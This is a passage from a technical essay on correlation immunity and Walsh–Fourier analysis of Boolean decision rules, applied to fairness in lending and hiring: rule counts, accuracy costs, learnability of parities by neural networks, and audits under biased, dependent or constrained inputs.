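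When T leaves out exactly m inputs, the count is q no matter which inputs those are. This is why either all products of n − m inputs appear or none do, a fact mentioned in *A Parallel Approach in Computing Correlation Immunity up to Six Variables* (Etherington, Anderson and colleagues, 2016). The all-equal rule on three inputs has m = 1 and q = 1, so all three products of two inputs appear.

At order n − 1 the degree is at most 1, so the rule must be constant or an XOR of some of the inputs, possibly with the answer reversed. An XOR of k inputs has order k − 1, so of these XORs only the parity of all n inputs qualifies. At order n − 2, a balanced rule must be an XOR of at least n − 1 inputs.

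Unbalanced rules, which accept more or fewer than half of all rows, face further limits. Etherington and colleagues cite a proof by Tarannikov and others that the order of a non-constant unbalanced rule is at most (3n − 5)/4. They also cite a bound by Bierbrauer and Friedman, which implies that a rule of order m that accepts anyone must accept at least 1 − n/(2(m + 1)) of all rows. With 20 inputs, order 11 requires an acceptance rate of at least 16.7%, so a university that wants to admit a tenth of its applicants cannot go beyond order 10.

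Rules of lower order need not resemble parity. The nonlinearity of a rule is the smallest number of rows in which it differs from any XOR of inputs or its reverse. Potapov proves that rules with the greatest nonlinearity their order allows also have the greatest degree that Siegenthaler's inequality allows. Etherington and colleagues found 384 five-input rules of order 2 that differ from every XOR in at least 12 of the 32 rows, and all have degree 3.

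### How many rules remain

Etherington and colleagues counted the rules of each order for up to six inputs. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the share of all rules that have equal acceptance rates for the two values of one chosen input. This share is C(2^n, 2^(n−1)) divided by the total number of rules.

| Inputs | All rules | Order 1 or higher | Share | Order 2 or higher | Share with parity on one chosen input |
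|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 25% | 2 | 38% |
| 3 | 256 | 18 | 7.0% | 4 | 27% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 648 | 0.99% | 12 | 20% |
| 5 | 4.3 billion | 3,140,062 | 0.073% | 1,058 | 14% |
| 6 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 5.0 × 10^14 | 0.0027% | 47 million | 10% |

With three inputs, 18 rules have order 1 or higher. Two are constant, and two are the parity of all three inputs and its reverse. Six depend only on whether two of the inputs match. Four accept only two opposite corners of the cube, and four reject only two opposite corners. If one of the inputs is income, none of them accepts people with high incomes more often than people with low incomes.

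For up to five inputs, a computer can check every truth table. Etherington and colleagues built a circuit that tests 100 million rules a second, but at that speed checking every six-input rule would take almost 6,000 years. Instead, they split each truth table into halves and used a program to find halves that match. This works because a Walsh coefficient is a sum over rows, so it is zero when the contributions of the two halves cancel. OEIS's *Balanced colorings of n-cube* lists the same counts for order 1 and extends them to seven inputs, where about one rule in two million meets the condition.

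For larger n, Canfield and colleagues estimate the share of rules that have order k or higher as

2^(Q−k) · (2^(n−1)·π)^(−(M−1)/2)

where M is the number of sets of at most k inputs, including the empty set, and Q is the sum of their sizes. At order 1 this is 2^(n−1)/(2^(n−1)·π)^(n/2), which has a simple explanation. A random rule has no acceptance gap on one chosen input with probability of about 1/√(2^(n−1)·π), and order 1 requires this for all n inputs. The factor 2^(n−1) is there because a zero gap on one input makes the number of accepted rows even, which doubles the chance of a zero gap on each of the others.

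The estimate is 15% too high for six inputs and 10% too high for seven. For 20 inputs, it puts the share of rules with parity on every input at about 4 × 10^−57, compared with about one in 1,300 for parity on one chosen input.

Denisov published the formula for fixed k in 1992 and withdrew it in 2000. Canfield and colleagues showed that the original result was correct and traced the withdrawal to a mistake in inverting a matrix. Their proof also covers orders k that grow with the number of inputs n, up to about n/(6·log2 n).

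The condition should be judged by whether any of the rules that satisfy it makes good decisions, not by how few of them there are. Scorecards are also a vanishingly small share of all rules, and lenders use them successfully.

### The accuracy a rule gives up

Suppose a lender wants its rule f to agree as often as possible with a target rule t, such as the decisions an expert would make. Write c_f and c_t for the two rules' Walsh coefficients. With uniform inputs, the share of rows on which the rules agree is

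1/2 + 2(c_f(∅) − 1/2)(c_t(∅) − 1/2) + 2·Σ_{S≠∅} c_f(S)·c_t(S)

This follows from coding both decisions as +1 and −1. Their product is +1 where they agree and −1 where they differ, so the agreement is (1 + the average product)/2. By Parseval's theorem, the average product is a sum over coefficients. If f has order m, all terms for sets of 1 to m inputs vanish, so the rule can match the target only through the overall acceptance rates and the target's coefficients on sets of more than m inputs.

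Suppose the target is the majority of five inputs, which accepts anyone with at least three of five qualifications. Its coefficient is 3/16 on each single input, −1/16 on each set of three, 3/16 on all five, and zero on each pair and each set of four. Single inputs account for 70% of the variance, and a correlation-immune rule of order 1 can use none of that.

At order 4, the only candidates are parity, its reverse, and the constant rules, which agree with the target on half the rows. Parity has a coefficient of 1/2 on the full set of five inputs, so it agrees on 1/2 + 2·(1/2)·(3/16) = 11/16 of the rows, or 68.75%. It accepts people with one, three or five qualifications, so it gives the loan to someone with only one and rejects someone with four.

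Lowering the order to 1 does not allow higher accuracy. Let F and T be the rule and the target, coded as +1 and −1. Since F is uncorrelated with every input, subtracting (x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5)/3 from T leaves the average of F·T unchanged. This average therefore cannot exceed the average absolute value of the difference. The difference is zero for people with one or four qualifications and has size 2/3 in the other 22 of the 32 rows, so its average size is 11/24. Agreement is then at most 1/2 + 11/48, about 72.9%, or 23.3 rows. Both rules accept an even number of rows, so the number of rows on which they agree is also even. It is therefore at most 22, which is 68.75% again.

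A randomized rule of order 1 can reach 72.9% accuracy, but only by making perverse decisions. It accepts everyone with no qualifications, two thirds of people with one, a third of those with four, and nobody with all five. It follows the target for people with two or three.

Now suppose that one of the five "qualifications" is being a man, and that the lender requires parity only on sex. The target accepts 11 of the 16 rows for men and 5 of the 16 for women. Any rule that accepts equally many rows for each sex must differ from the target on at least six rows, so it can agree on at most 26 of the 32, or 81.25%. In general, the most accurate rule with parity on one input i agrees with the target on a fraction 1 − |c_t({i})| of the rows.

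The lender can reach 81.25% agreement with the target by ignoring sex and requiring at least three of the other four qualifications. The six changed decisions all concern men with exactly two of those four, whom the target had accepted only because they were men. The lost agreement therefore measures how far the target relied on sex, and parity on sex would not have reduced agreement if the target had ignored sex.

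The same counting works for intersections:

| Requirement | Highest agreement with the majority of five |
|---|---|
| Parity on one input | 81.25% |
| Parity across the 4 groups that two inputs define | 81.25% |
| Parity across the 8 groups that three inputs define | 68.75% |
| Parity across the 16 groups that four inputs define | 68.75% |
| Correlation immunity of order 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 68.75% |
| Correlation immunity of order 5 | 50% |

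Order 1 on all five inputs thus reduces accuracy as much as parity across every intersection of four of them, although it guarantees equal rates only for groups defined by a single input. If sex and race are the protected inputs and the other three are qualifications, the lender can achieve full intersectional parity with 81.25% accuracy by accepting people who have at least two qualifications. Order 1 on all five inputs forbids that rule because it accepts people with a given qualification more often than people without it.

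The difference grows with the number of inputs. For the employer who counted sex as one of 25 equally weighted items, parity on sex allows 92% agreement with the original test. Order 1 on all 25 items allows at most about 76%, by the argument with the subtracted sum, and to reach that ceiling the employer would have to reject everyone with 16 or more points. The full condition is a poor fairness requirement because it reduces accuracy to equalise acceptance rates between qualified and unqualified people, which nobody has asked for.

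### Nearly resilient rules

Exact zeros are rare in practice, so it is also useful to know how close an ordinary rule can come to resiliency. Dachman-Soled, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Approximate resilience, monotonicity, and the complexity of agnostic learning*, define a measure of this. With decisions coded as +1 and −1, a rule f is α-approximately d-resilient if some d-resilient function g, with values anywhere from −1 to 1, satisfies

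average of |f − g| ≤ α

The function g describes a randomized rule that accepts each row with probability (1 + g)/2. This rule disagrees with the original rule with probability at most α/2. For the majority of five, the best randomized rule of order 1 disagrees with it 27.1% of the time, so 13/24 is the smallest α for which the majority of five is α-approximately 1-resilient.

Dachman-Soled and colleagues prove that f is α-approximately d-resilient exactly when every polynomial of degree at most d differs from f by at least 1 − α on average. The argument above used one polynomial of this kind, (x1 + … + x5)/3, which has degree 1. The theorem implies that subtracting the polynomial of degree at most d closest to f on average always gives the exact accuracy ceiling for randomized resilient rules.

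An exactly resilient rule cannot be monotone in an input it uses. But Dachman-Soled and colleagues prove that, for every α > 0, some monotone rules are α-approximately resilient up to an order that grows almost as fast as α√n.

One example is the Tribes function, which divides the questions into lists and accepts anyone who answers yes to every question in at least one list. Many eligibility rules have this form, offering several ways to qualify. With 22 lists of five questions, the rule accepts 50.3% of all rows, and each answer changes the acceptance rate by 3.2 percentage points, compared with 7.6 points in a majority vote on 111 questions. Single answers account for 11% of the variance in the Tribes rule and 64% in the majority vote. As the number of questions grows, Tribes comes arbitrarily close to a resilient function.

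A monotone rule can be nearly resilient because many inputs each matter a little. In such a rule, a small acceptance gap on sex still means that sex rarely decides the outcome, so a lender can't use near-resilience to hide its use of sex.

### Why such rules are hard to learn

Dachman-Soled and colleagues introduced approximate resilience to study agnostic learning. An agnostic learner receives examples labelled by an arbitrary rule and must do almost as well as the best rule in some class, even if no rule in the class fits perfectly. They consider statistical query algorithms, which use only approximate averages over the examples. Most learning methods have a statistical query version.

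Suppose the class contains an α-approximately d-resilient rule that depends on relatively few of the n inputs, along with every copy of that rule on other sets of inputs. A statistical query algorithm then needs a number of steps that grows as n to a power proportional to d to do noticeably better than random guessing, even when some rule in the class has an error rate of only α/2. This is because two d-resilient functions that share at most d inputs are uncorrelated, so a query that would detect one reveals nothing about the other. The learner therefore has to search through a huge number of candidates; for example, there are about 75 million ways to choose five inputs from 100.

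Conversely, if low-degree polynomials approximate every rule in the class well, one can learn the class by fitting a polynomial to the examples, in a number of steps that grows roughly as n^d. Both results assume independent inputs, and Dachman-Soled and colleagues note that the equivalence fails for some populations with dependent inputs.

*Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions* (2025) applies the theory to functions built up in layers. As layers are added, the share of a function's variance that comes from small sets of inputs shrinks exponentially. The functions are therefore approximately resilient, which makes them hard to learn.

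### Whether training would produce them

Training a model for accuracy usually does not push it toward correlation immunity. If the target is the majority of five inputs, any model that gets more than 22 of the 32 rows right must be correlated with at least one input. Training could produce a resilient rule only if the labels depended on a combination of inputs, such as an XOR, and the training method could find that combination.

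Standard neural networks can learn an XOR that combines only a few inputs. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) summarises the known bounds for learning an XOR of k out of n inputs. Statistical query algorithms need a number of examples that grows at least as n^(k−1), and researchers conjecture that the number of training steps for standard networks grows the same way. At that rate, ignoring constant factors, an XOR of two inputs among 100 would take about 100 steps, and an XOR of five would take 100 million. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) showed that ordinary gradient training can learn small XORs with close to the least computation thought possible. The rule that accepts black men and white women is an XOR of two inputs, so a network could easily learn it from data that contained the pattern.

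Large XORs are much harder to learn. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) study networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent with random perturbations. Such a network needs only k + 1 hidden units to compute an XOR of k inputs, but they prove that training from standard random starting weights takes a number of steps exponential in k to make meaningful progress. The gradient depends on the Walsh coefficient of each hidden unit's threshold rule on those k inputs. For random weights, this coefficient is almost always exponentially small.

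The examples contain enough information to recover an XOR. An XOR is a linear equation in bits, so Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving such equations, can find it from roughly as many examples as there are inputs. But as Dachman-Soled and colleagues point out, that method fails if even a few labels are wrong, which is likely in lending data.

The starting weights also affect whether training succeeds. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) proves that gradient training can learn an XOR of all or almost all the inputs if each weight starts at +1 or −1 at random, but gives a hardness result for normally distributed starting weights. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) describes a model in which parity creates no false minima of the kind the paper analyses, but the loss is extremely flat on the way down from a half-learned solution, which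 can still make training hard.

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, have a further bias against parity. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) counts how many single-input flips change a function's output on each row. For parity, every flip changes the output on every row. The paper proves that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function with many rows where few flips matter. Parity therefore takes up a negligible part of the space of possible weights. In the paper's experiments, transformers reliably learned the majority rule. *Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) likewise found an XOR of four inputs among 20 much harder to learn than a majority of five among 20. When some input bits were wrong, many training runs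 on the XOR failed.

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026), however, derives a favourable learning bound for the parity of all inputs when the model writes out intermediate steps, and a much weaker bound when it must answer without them.

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, measured how large an XOR a network can learn. The inputs were strings of bits, and half of the bits in each string counted towards the XOR. With 8,000 examples, both a transformer and a simpler network reliably learned the rule for 16-bit strings, although they had seen only about an eighth of the possible strings. With ten times as many examples, the simpler network learned the rule for 22-bit strings. The transformer did worse with the larger dataset unless it also had more training steps.

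Another of Paren's experiments is closer to lending, where many features each predict repayment a little. The data contained five simple features that each matched the label 60% of the time and one XOR that always matched it. With 8,000 examples, both networks struggled to use the XOR once its string reached 10 bits, or 14 bits when the weak features were at their simplest. They still fitted the training data almost perfectly but did poorly on new cases. A lender's model will probably also learn to use income and repayment history long before it learns a complicated XOR, so high-order immunity is unlikely to appear by accident. An XOR of two protected attributes, however, is simple enough that a lender should test for it.

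## What happens when the inputs are not independent fair coins

Correlation immunity gives every row of the truth table the same weight. Real applicants are not spread evenly across the rows, so a rule can have no acceptance gap in one population and a large one in another. How much of the guarantee still holds depends on the rule's order of correlation immunity and on how the population's inputs differ from independent fair coins.

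### Biased inputs

An uneven split in one input can make acceptance rates differ across the values of another, as in the XOR of race and sex. If x2 is +1 for 70% of people regardless of x1, a rule that accepts when x1 and x2 agree will accept 70% of people with x1 = +1 and 30% of those with x1 = −1.

For independent inputs in general, let μ_j be the average of x_j. It is 0 for a fair coin and 0.4 when 70% of people have the value +1. Averaging the Walsh expansion over the other inputs gives

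acceptance gap on input i = 2 · Σ_{S∌i} c(S∪{i}) · Π_{j∈S} μ_j

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, including the empty set. If the other inputs are fair coins, only 2c({i}) remains. In the example, c({1,2}) = 1/2, so the gap is 2 · 1/2 · 0.4, or 40 percentage points. The average of x_i itself does not appear in the formula. With independent inputs, the gap between men and women therefore depends on how the other features are split, but not on the share of men.

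Bias has less effect on parity rules with more inputs because the inputs' averages multiply. If each input is +1 for 70% of people, the gap is 16 points for the parity of three inputs and 2.6 points for the parity of five.

Relationships like this also occur in nature. *Learning Bayesian Network Structure from Correlation-Immune Data* (Lantz, Ray and Page, 2007) gives the example of fruit flies, whose survival is an XOR of their sex and whether they express the gene SxL. If the same share of males and females express the gene, survival is uncorrelated with sex only when that share is exactly half.

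### Moving a rule to a new population

Hellerstein and colleagues proved that randomly skewing the full truth table exposes a relevant input, which also explains why correlation immunity rarely holds when the population changes.

Skewing picks a preferred value for each input and a number p between 0 and 1. It multiplies the weight of each row by p for every input that has its preferred value and by 1 − p for every input that does not. The reweighted table describes a population in which each input independently takes its preferred value with probability p. For at least one relevant input, the acceptance gap in this population is a polynomial in p that is not identically zero. If the rule has r relevant inputs, the polynomial has degree at most r − 1, so the gap is zero for at most r − 1 values of p, and a random p is almost surely not one of them.

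A rule can also be immune in a biased population and fail with fair coins. Hellerstein and colleagues construct one that, with three inputs, accepts people who answer yes to exactly two questions. If each answer is yes with probability p, the rule accepts 2p(1 − p) of the people who answer yes to a given question and p² of those who answer no. The gap is p(2 − 3p), which is zero when p = 2/3:

| Share of yeses on each question | Accepted among those answering yes | Accepted among those answering no | Gap |
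|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| 60% | 48% | 36% | 12 points |
| 66.7% | 44.4% | 44.4% | 0 |
| 70% | 42% | 49% | −7 points |

For some values of p, no such rule exists. The polynomials have whole-number coefficients, so the gap cannot be zero when p is not a root of any polynomial of this kind. One such value is 1/π, or about 32%. If every answer is yes with that probability, only the two constant rules are correlation immune, however many questions there are.

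The skewing theorem guarantees a gap on at least one relevant input, but that input might be income rather than sex. Hellerstein and colleagues also cite a result by Mossel and others: if each input's bias is a separate random number, every input that the rule uses has a gap with probability 1. This follows from the gap formula above, which is a polynomial in the averages μ_j. The polynomial is zero everywhere only if every Walsh coefficient on a set containing i is zero, and then the rule ignores i.

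A lender whose rule uses sex may therefore find equal acceptance rates for men and women in the region where it developed the rule, but it should expect a gap when it uses the rule elsewhere. If the inputs are independent, a rule that ignores sex has no gap anywhere. For a rule that uses sex, a gap appears with probability 1 but may be too small to matter, and it is tiny near a root of the polynomial.

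The population also affects what a learning algorithm finds. Lantz and colleagues consider a target that is the XOR of two features among a hundred. If all the features are evenly split, neither of the two predicts the target on its own, so a tree-building algorithm is no more likely to choose them than any other feature. But if each feature is 1 in 75% of cases, the target is 1 in 75% of the cases where one of the two features is 0 and in 25% of those where it is 1. With a large enough sample, the algorithm will almost certainly choose one of the two and can then easily find the other. So if a lender's data contains an XOR pattern, the lender is more likely to end up with an XOR rule when the population is unevenly split, and also more likely to notice the resulting gap.

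### Dependent inputs

Hellerstein and colleagues extend the definition of correlation immunity to biased inputs but not to dependent ones, because when inputs are dependent, even an input that the rule ignores can have a gap. Walsh coefficients can still describe this case if we also compute them for the population's distribution.

Let P(x) be the share of people in row x of the truth table, and let D(x) = 2^n · P(x). This weight function is 1 on every row if the inputs are uniform, and 2 on a row that is twice as common as it would be then. The population average of any quantity is the average of D times that quantity over the table. The Walsh coefficients of D are

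b(S) = average of D·χ_S over the table = average of χ_S in the population

so b(∅) = 1 and b({i}) = μ_i. For two evenly split inputs, b({i,j}) is their correlation. *Interaction is necessary for distributed learning with privacy or communication constraints* (2019) defines the coefficients of a population in the same way and gives the average of f in the population, here the acceptance rate, as the sum of b(S)·c(S) over all sets S.

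The same method gives the average of f·χ_T for any set T. Replacing D by its Walsh expansion produces

E[f·χ_T] = Σ_S b(S) · (average of f·χ_S·χ_T over the table) = Σ_S b(S) · c(S△T)

Here S△T is the set of inputs in exactly one of S and T, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the symmetric difference. The last step holds because χ_S·χ_T is the product of those inputs, as shown earlier. A coefficient on a large set can therefore contribute to the correlation with a single protected input if the remaining inputs in the set have a nonzero average product in the population.

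In the lender's rule, for example, c({3}) = c({1,3}) = 1/4. If one applicant in ten is self-employed, b({1}) = 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. If the inputs are otherwise independent and fair, E[f·x3] = 1/4 − 0.8/4 = 0.05. Because men and women are equally common, the gap is twice this value, or 10 percentage points, which matches a direct count. More generally, if a share s of people have x_i = +1, the gap is (E[f·x_i] − E[f]·b({i})) / (2s(1 − s)).

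### How much order a rule loses

D has degree d if b(S) = 0 for every set S of more than d inputs. A rule of order m then has order at least m − d in the population.

To prove this, let T contain between 1 and m − d inputs. In the sum for E[f·χ_T], only sets S of at most d inputs contribute, so S△T has at most m inputs. The rule's coefficient on such a set is zero unless the set is empty, which happens when S = T. Hence E[f·χ_T] = b(T)·c(∅). The same argument gives E[f] = c(∅), so

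E[f·χ_T] = E[f]·E[χ_T]

The decision is therefore uncorrelated with the product of every set of 1 to m − d inputs. As with uniform inputs, this makes it independent of every set of up to m − d inputs.

If the inputs are independent and only x_j is biased, D = 1 + μ_j·x_j, which has degree 1. A rule of order 2 therefore keeps order 1. This explains a weakness that Hellerstein and colleagues found in sequential skewing, a variant of skewing that biases one input at a time. Even with the full truth table, sequential skewing never exposes a relevant input of a function of order 2.

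A single correlation between two inputs can cost two orders. Take the parity of three inputs, which has order 2, and let x1 be the protected attribute. Suppose that each input is evenly split and that x1 is independent of the other two, but that x2 and x3 have a correlation of 0.6. Then D = 1 + 0.6·x2x3, which has degree 2, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The formula gives

E[f·x1] = c({1}) + b({2,3})·c({1,2,3}) = 0 + 0.6 · 1/2 = 0.3

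The rule accepts a person when x1 equals the product x2x3. That product is +1 for 80% of people, so the rule accepts 80% of people with x1 = +1 and 20% of those with x1 = −1.

The protected attribute, x1, has no proxy here, because x2 and x3 carry no information about it, even together. The acceptance gaps on x2 and x3 are both zero, so the only gap is on x1, the one input that is not correlated with either of the others. A lender that checked only for features associated with sex would not find the cause.

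For a real pool of applicants, the guarantee is usually empty. A nonzero function of degree d on n inputs is nonzero on at least 2^(n−d) rows. If 1,000 people apply and the lender records 20 yes-or-no features, D is nonzero on at most 1,000 of about a million rows, so its degree is at least 11. The rule would need order 12 or higher to guarantee even order 1 among these applicants.

The degree of D is a crude measure, though, because it ignores the size of the coefficients. Five independent inputs, each +1 for 70% of people, give D degree 5, yet the parity of those inputs has gaps of only 2.6 points. The lender has to compute the sum to know how much a departure from uniform inputs matters.

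### Contrasts between group rates

An auditor who knows the population can replace χ_S with functions that take account of it. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, define the scaled parity function

ψ_S(x) = χ_S(x) / (2^|S| · P(x_S))

where |S| is the number of inputs in S and P(x_S) is the share of people with the same values as x on those inputs. With uniform inputs, P(x_S) = 1/2^|S| and ψ_S is the same as χ_S. In other populations, the division gives people in rare groups more weight.

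When the auditor averages f·ψ_T over the population, each group's share cancels, which leaves

K(T) = E[f·ψ_T] = (1/2^|T|) · Σ_a χ_T(a) · (acceptance rate given x_T = a)

For a nonempty set S of inputs, K(S) is a contrast between group acceptance rates, with plus signs for half the groups and minus signs for the other half. For a single input, K({i}) is half the acceptance gap, regardless of the sizes of the two groups. For a pair, K({i,j}) is half the difference between the average rate of the two groups whose inputs match and that of the two groups whose inputs differ.

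If every combination of inputs occurs in the population, these contrasts give a version of the Xiao–Massey theorem for dependent inputs. The decision is independent of every set of at most m inputs exactly when K(T) = 0 for every set T of 1 to m inputs. If the group rates are equal, the positive and negative terms cancel, so K(T) = 0.

For the converse, suppose all the contrasts are zero, and start with the smallest sets. If K({i}) = 0, the two groups that input i defines have equal rates. Now take a larger set T, and suppose the rates are already equal for every smaller set. For each group that T defines, let the excess be the share of the population who are in the group and accepted, minus the share there would be at the overall acceptance rate. Two groups that differ in one input together form a group defined by a smaller set, so their excesses add up to zero. Flipping any input therefore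 reverses the sign of the excess, which must equal t·χ_T(a) for some number t. Dividing by the size of each group gives the deviation of its rate, and

K(T) = (t/2^|T|) · Σ_a 1/P(x_T = a)

The sum is positive, so if K(T) = 0, then t = 0 and all the rates are equal.

For the parity of three inputs with x2 and x3 correlated, K({1}) = 0.3 and K({1,2,3}) = 1/2. The contrasts on the other single inputs and on all three pairs are zero, so the contrasts correctly show that the failure is on x1.

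The new condition depends on the acceptance rates of actual groups, so the auditor can no longer certify a rule from its truth table alone, and the condition applied to the protected inputs is statistical parity in a different notation. It still has some value because it shows which set of attributes is responsible for a disparity and how many separate equations parity involves. But it has to be checked again for each new population.

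### Weights, contrasts and the order of the inputs

Ferrere and colleagues also prove that, when every combination of inputs occurs, each rule can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of the functions ψ_S. The weights equal the contrasts when the inputs are uniform, but can differ when the inputs are dependent, because the functions are no longer all orthogonal. The correlation between two evenly split inputs is the cosine of the angle between ψ_1 and ψ_2, so a correlation of 0.6 narrows the angle from 90 degrees to 53.

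In a population with equally many men and women, where 60% of men and 40% of women have high incomes, the rule based only on income produces a 20-point gap between the sexes, so its contrast on sex is 0.1. But its weight on sex is zero, because the rule does not use sex, and Ferrere and colleagues show that unused inputs drop out of the weighted sum. An auditor who mistook the weights for contrasts would miss the whole gap, because the weights show whether a rule uses an attribute, while the contrasts measure whether its decisions are correlated with that attribute.

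Heidari, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Relevant Information via a Discrete Fourier Expansion*, had taken another approach to choose useful features for prediction. They rescale each input to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then multiply together the rescaled inputs in each set. Taking the sets in a fixed order (∅, {1}, {2}, {1,2}, {3} and so on), they subtract from each product the part that the earlier functions already account for, and rescale what is left. The resulting functions are orthogonal, so the coefficient of f on each is the population average of f times that function. Parseval's theorem also holds again, so the squared coefficients add up to the acceptance rate.

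The drawback is that the coefficients depend on how the auditor numbers the inputs. For the rule based on income, the methods give:

| Method | Sex | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast K | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Weight on ψ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Heidari and colleagues, sex first | 0.1 | 0.49 |
| Heidari and colleagues, income first | 0 | 0.5 |

If income comes first, the method attributes everything that sex and income share to income, and the coefficient on sex vanishes. A lender that wanted to look fair could choose that order, so an auditor should number the protected inputs first. Any function of the protected inputs alone can then be written as a combination of the functions for sets of protected inputs. The decision is independent of the protected inputs jointly exactly when the coefficients on those functions are all zero, leaving aside the one on the empty set. The sum of the squares of these coefficients,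 again without the one on the empty set, divided by the variance of the decision, is the Sobol index of the protected inputs. *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (2024) uses population-dependent coefficients to estimate a model's acceptance gap, among other properties.

Heidari and Khardon (2025), in *Learning DNF through Generalized Fourier Representations*, object that the earlier functions are unknown until someone has collected data, which makes it hard to prove in advance what an algorithm can learn. They instead build functions from a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from some inputs, the parents, to others whose probabilities depend on them. From each input, they subtract its average among people with the same values on its parents, then divide by the standard deviation in that group.

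In the income example, an arrow from sex to income gives the same coefficients as putting sex first, and an arrow from income to sex gives the same ones as putting income first. Heidari and Khardon point out that an input the rule ignores can have a nonzero coefficient. This is inconvenient for their purposes because it makes the expansion less sparse, but a fairness auditor needs such coefficients because a rule that ignores sex can still have a gap.

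### Impossible combinations

The theorem about contrasts requires every combination of inputs to occur, which standard ways of preparing data make impossible. One-hot coding, for example, turns a category into yes-or-no columns with exactly one yes, so a category with six values uses only six of the 64 possible combinations. One dataset that Ferrere and colleagues analyse describes 8,124 mushrooms in 116 such columns, which have about 8 × 10^34 possible combinations.

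A group with no members has no acceptance rate, so some contrasts are undefined. Many weighted sums then fit the same decisions. Ferrere and colleagues choose among them with a penalty that favours few, small weights, and they acknowledge that no known method identifies a uniquely best sum. A small weight on a protected column may therefore come from the penalty rather than the rule.

The ordinary truth table, by contrast, contains rows for combinations of features that no person can have, and the rule's output on those rows affects every Walsh coefficient. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (Cooper and Bousdira, 2026) shows that ignoring constraints between features can make a fair decision look unfair, or vice versa.

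Their example of a false alarm is a model that decides which employees get a bonus. The data record sex in two columns, male and female, and the example assumes that every employee has a yes in exactly one. The model grants the bonus to employees who are male and have achieved their goals, and to those who are female and have achieved their goals. Every real employee who achieves their goals therefore gets the bonus, regardless of sex. But the truth table also includes rows with a no in both columns, which the model rejects even when the goals are achieved. Changing "male" from no to yes in one of those rows wins the bonus, so the model appears to depend on sex.

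In the example of a hidden dependence, an adoption agency decides whether a couple may adopt a child. It uses three features: whether the child is the same race as the first parent (s1), whether the child is the same race as the second parent (s2), and whether the parents are the same race as each other (s). Cooper and Bousdira treat s as the protected feature, because using it could discriminate against mixed-race couples, and assume that the agency may favour parents of the child's race. The agency accepts if s1 and s2 are both true, or if both are false and s is true.

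If two of the three features are true, the third must be true as well, which rules out three of the eight rows. The other five are:

| s1 | s2 | s | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | accept |
| false | false | true | accept |
| true | false | false | reject |
| false | true | false | reject |
| false | false | false | reject |

The agency accepts every same-race couple and rejects every mixed-race couple. But the full truth table gives acceptance rates of 50% for same-race couples and 25% for mixed-race couples. The 25% comes from an impossible case that the rule would accept, a mixed-race couple who are both of the child's race.

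The truth table cannot distinguish the bonus model from the adoption rule by the gap or the influence of the protected feature:

| Rule and protected feature | Gap over the truth table | Influence over the truth table | Gap among real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus model: male | 25 points | 25% | 0, if men and women achieve their goals equally often |
| Adoption rule: parents of the same race | 25 points | 25% | 100 points |
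| Accept when b ⊕ c = 1, where a = b ⊕ c: feature a | 0 | 0% | 100 points |

The last row is adapted from another of Cooper and Bousdira's examples, in which a protected feature a always equals the XOR of two other features, b and c. A rule that accepts when b ⊕ c = 1 does not use a as an input, and it has order 1 over the truth table. Among real people, it accepts exactly those with a = 1. In the ±1 coding, if b and c are independent and fair, D = 1 − x_a·x_b·x_c, so b({a,b,c}) = −1. The rule's coefficient on {b,c} is −1/2, so the weight-function formula gives E[f·x_a] = (−1)·(−1/2) = 1/2, which corresponds to a gap of 100 points.

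Heidari and colleagues' method can handle this case because it drops any function that the earlier ones fully determine, leaving four of the eight. If a comes first, its coefficient is 1/2, which correctly reflects the gap. If b and c come first, the method drops the function for a. Heidari and colleagues call such features statistically redundant. Removing them is sensible for prediction, but in an audit it would delete the protected attribute from a rule that follows it perfectly.

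Constraints also limit the test of flipping one input. Cooper and Bousdira imagine a law that allows only women to take three months of parental leave. Suppose an employer gives a bonus only to men. A woman who has taken the leave does not get the bonus, but no possible employee differs from her only in sex, so no comparison can prove that her sex was the reason.

Cooper and Bousdira solve this by judging a decision by its explanations. An explanation is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the decision for every possible person who shares them. They discard any explanation that covers only some of the people covered by another, and call a decision unfair if every remaining explanation includes a protected feature. By this test, the woman's refusal is unfair because the only explanation is that she is a woman. Every decision under the adoption rule is also unfair, because the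 only explanation is whether the parents are of the same race.

An agency that accepted couples if at least one parent was of the child's race would pass even the strictest version of this test, in which no explanation may include a protected feature. But it might not satisfy parity. If the five possible rows were equally common, it would accept half of the same-race couples and two thirds of the mixed-race couples.

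Cooper and Bousdira prove that when no constraint links protected features to unprotected ones, the tests based on explanations agree with a simpler test, which requires that any two possible people who differ only in protected features get the same decision. The result covers the bonus model and any rule whose only constraints come from one-hot coding. For these, an auditor can remove the impossible rows and go back to flipping protected features, as long as they change all the columns for a category together.

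## How proxies carry a protected attribute into the decision

As the rule based only on income showed, leaving sex out of the inputs does not ensure equal acceptance rates when other features carry information about sex. The gap between the rates depends on the rule's Walsh coefficients and on how the proxies are related to sex and to one another. In simple cases, a short formula gives the exact gap.

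### A near copy among the inputs

Suppose a lender records an applicant's sex (x1, which is +1 for men and −1 for women) and whether the applicant's first name is usually a man's (x2, which is +1 if so and −1 if not). Half of the applicants are men, 90% of men have a man's name, and 90% of women have a woman's name. The lender accepts everyone with a man's name and nobody else, so its decision rule is f = 1/2 + x2/2.

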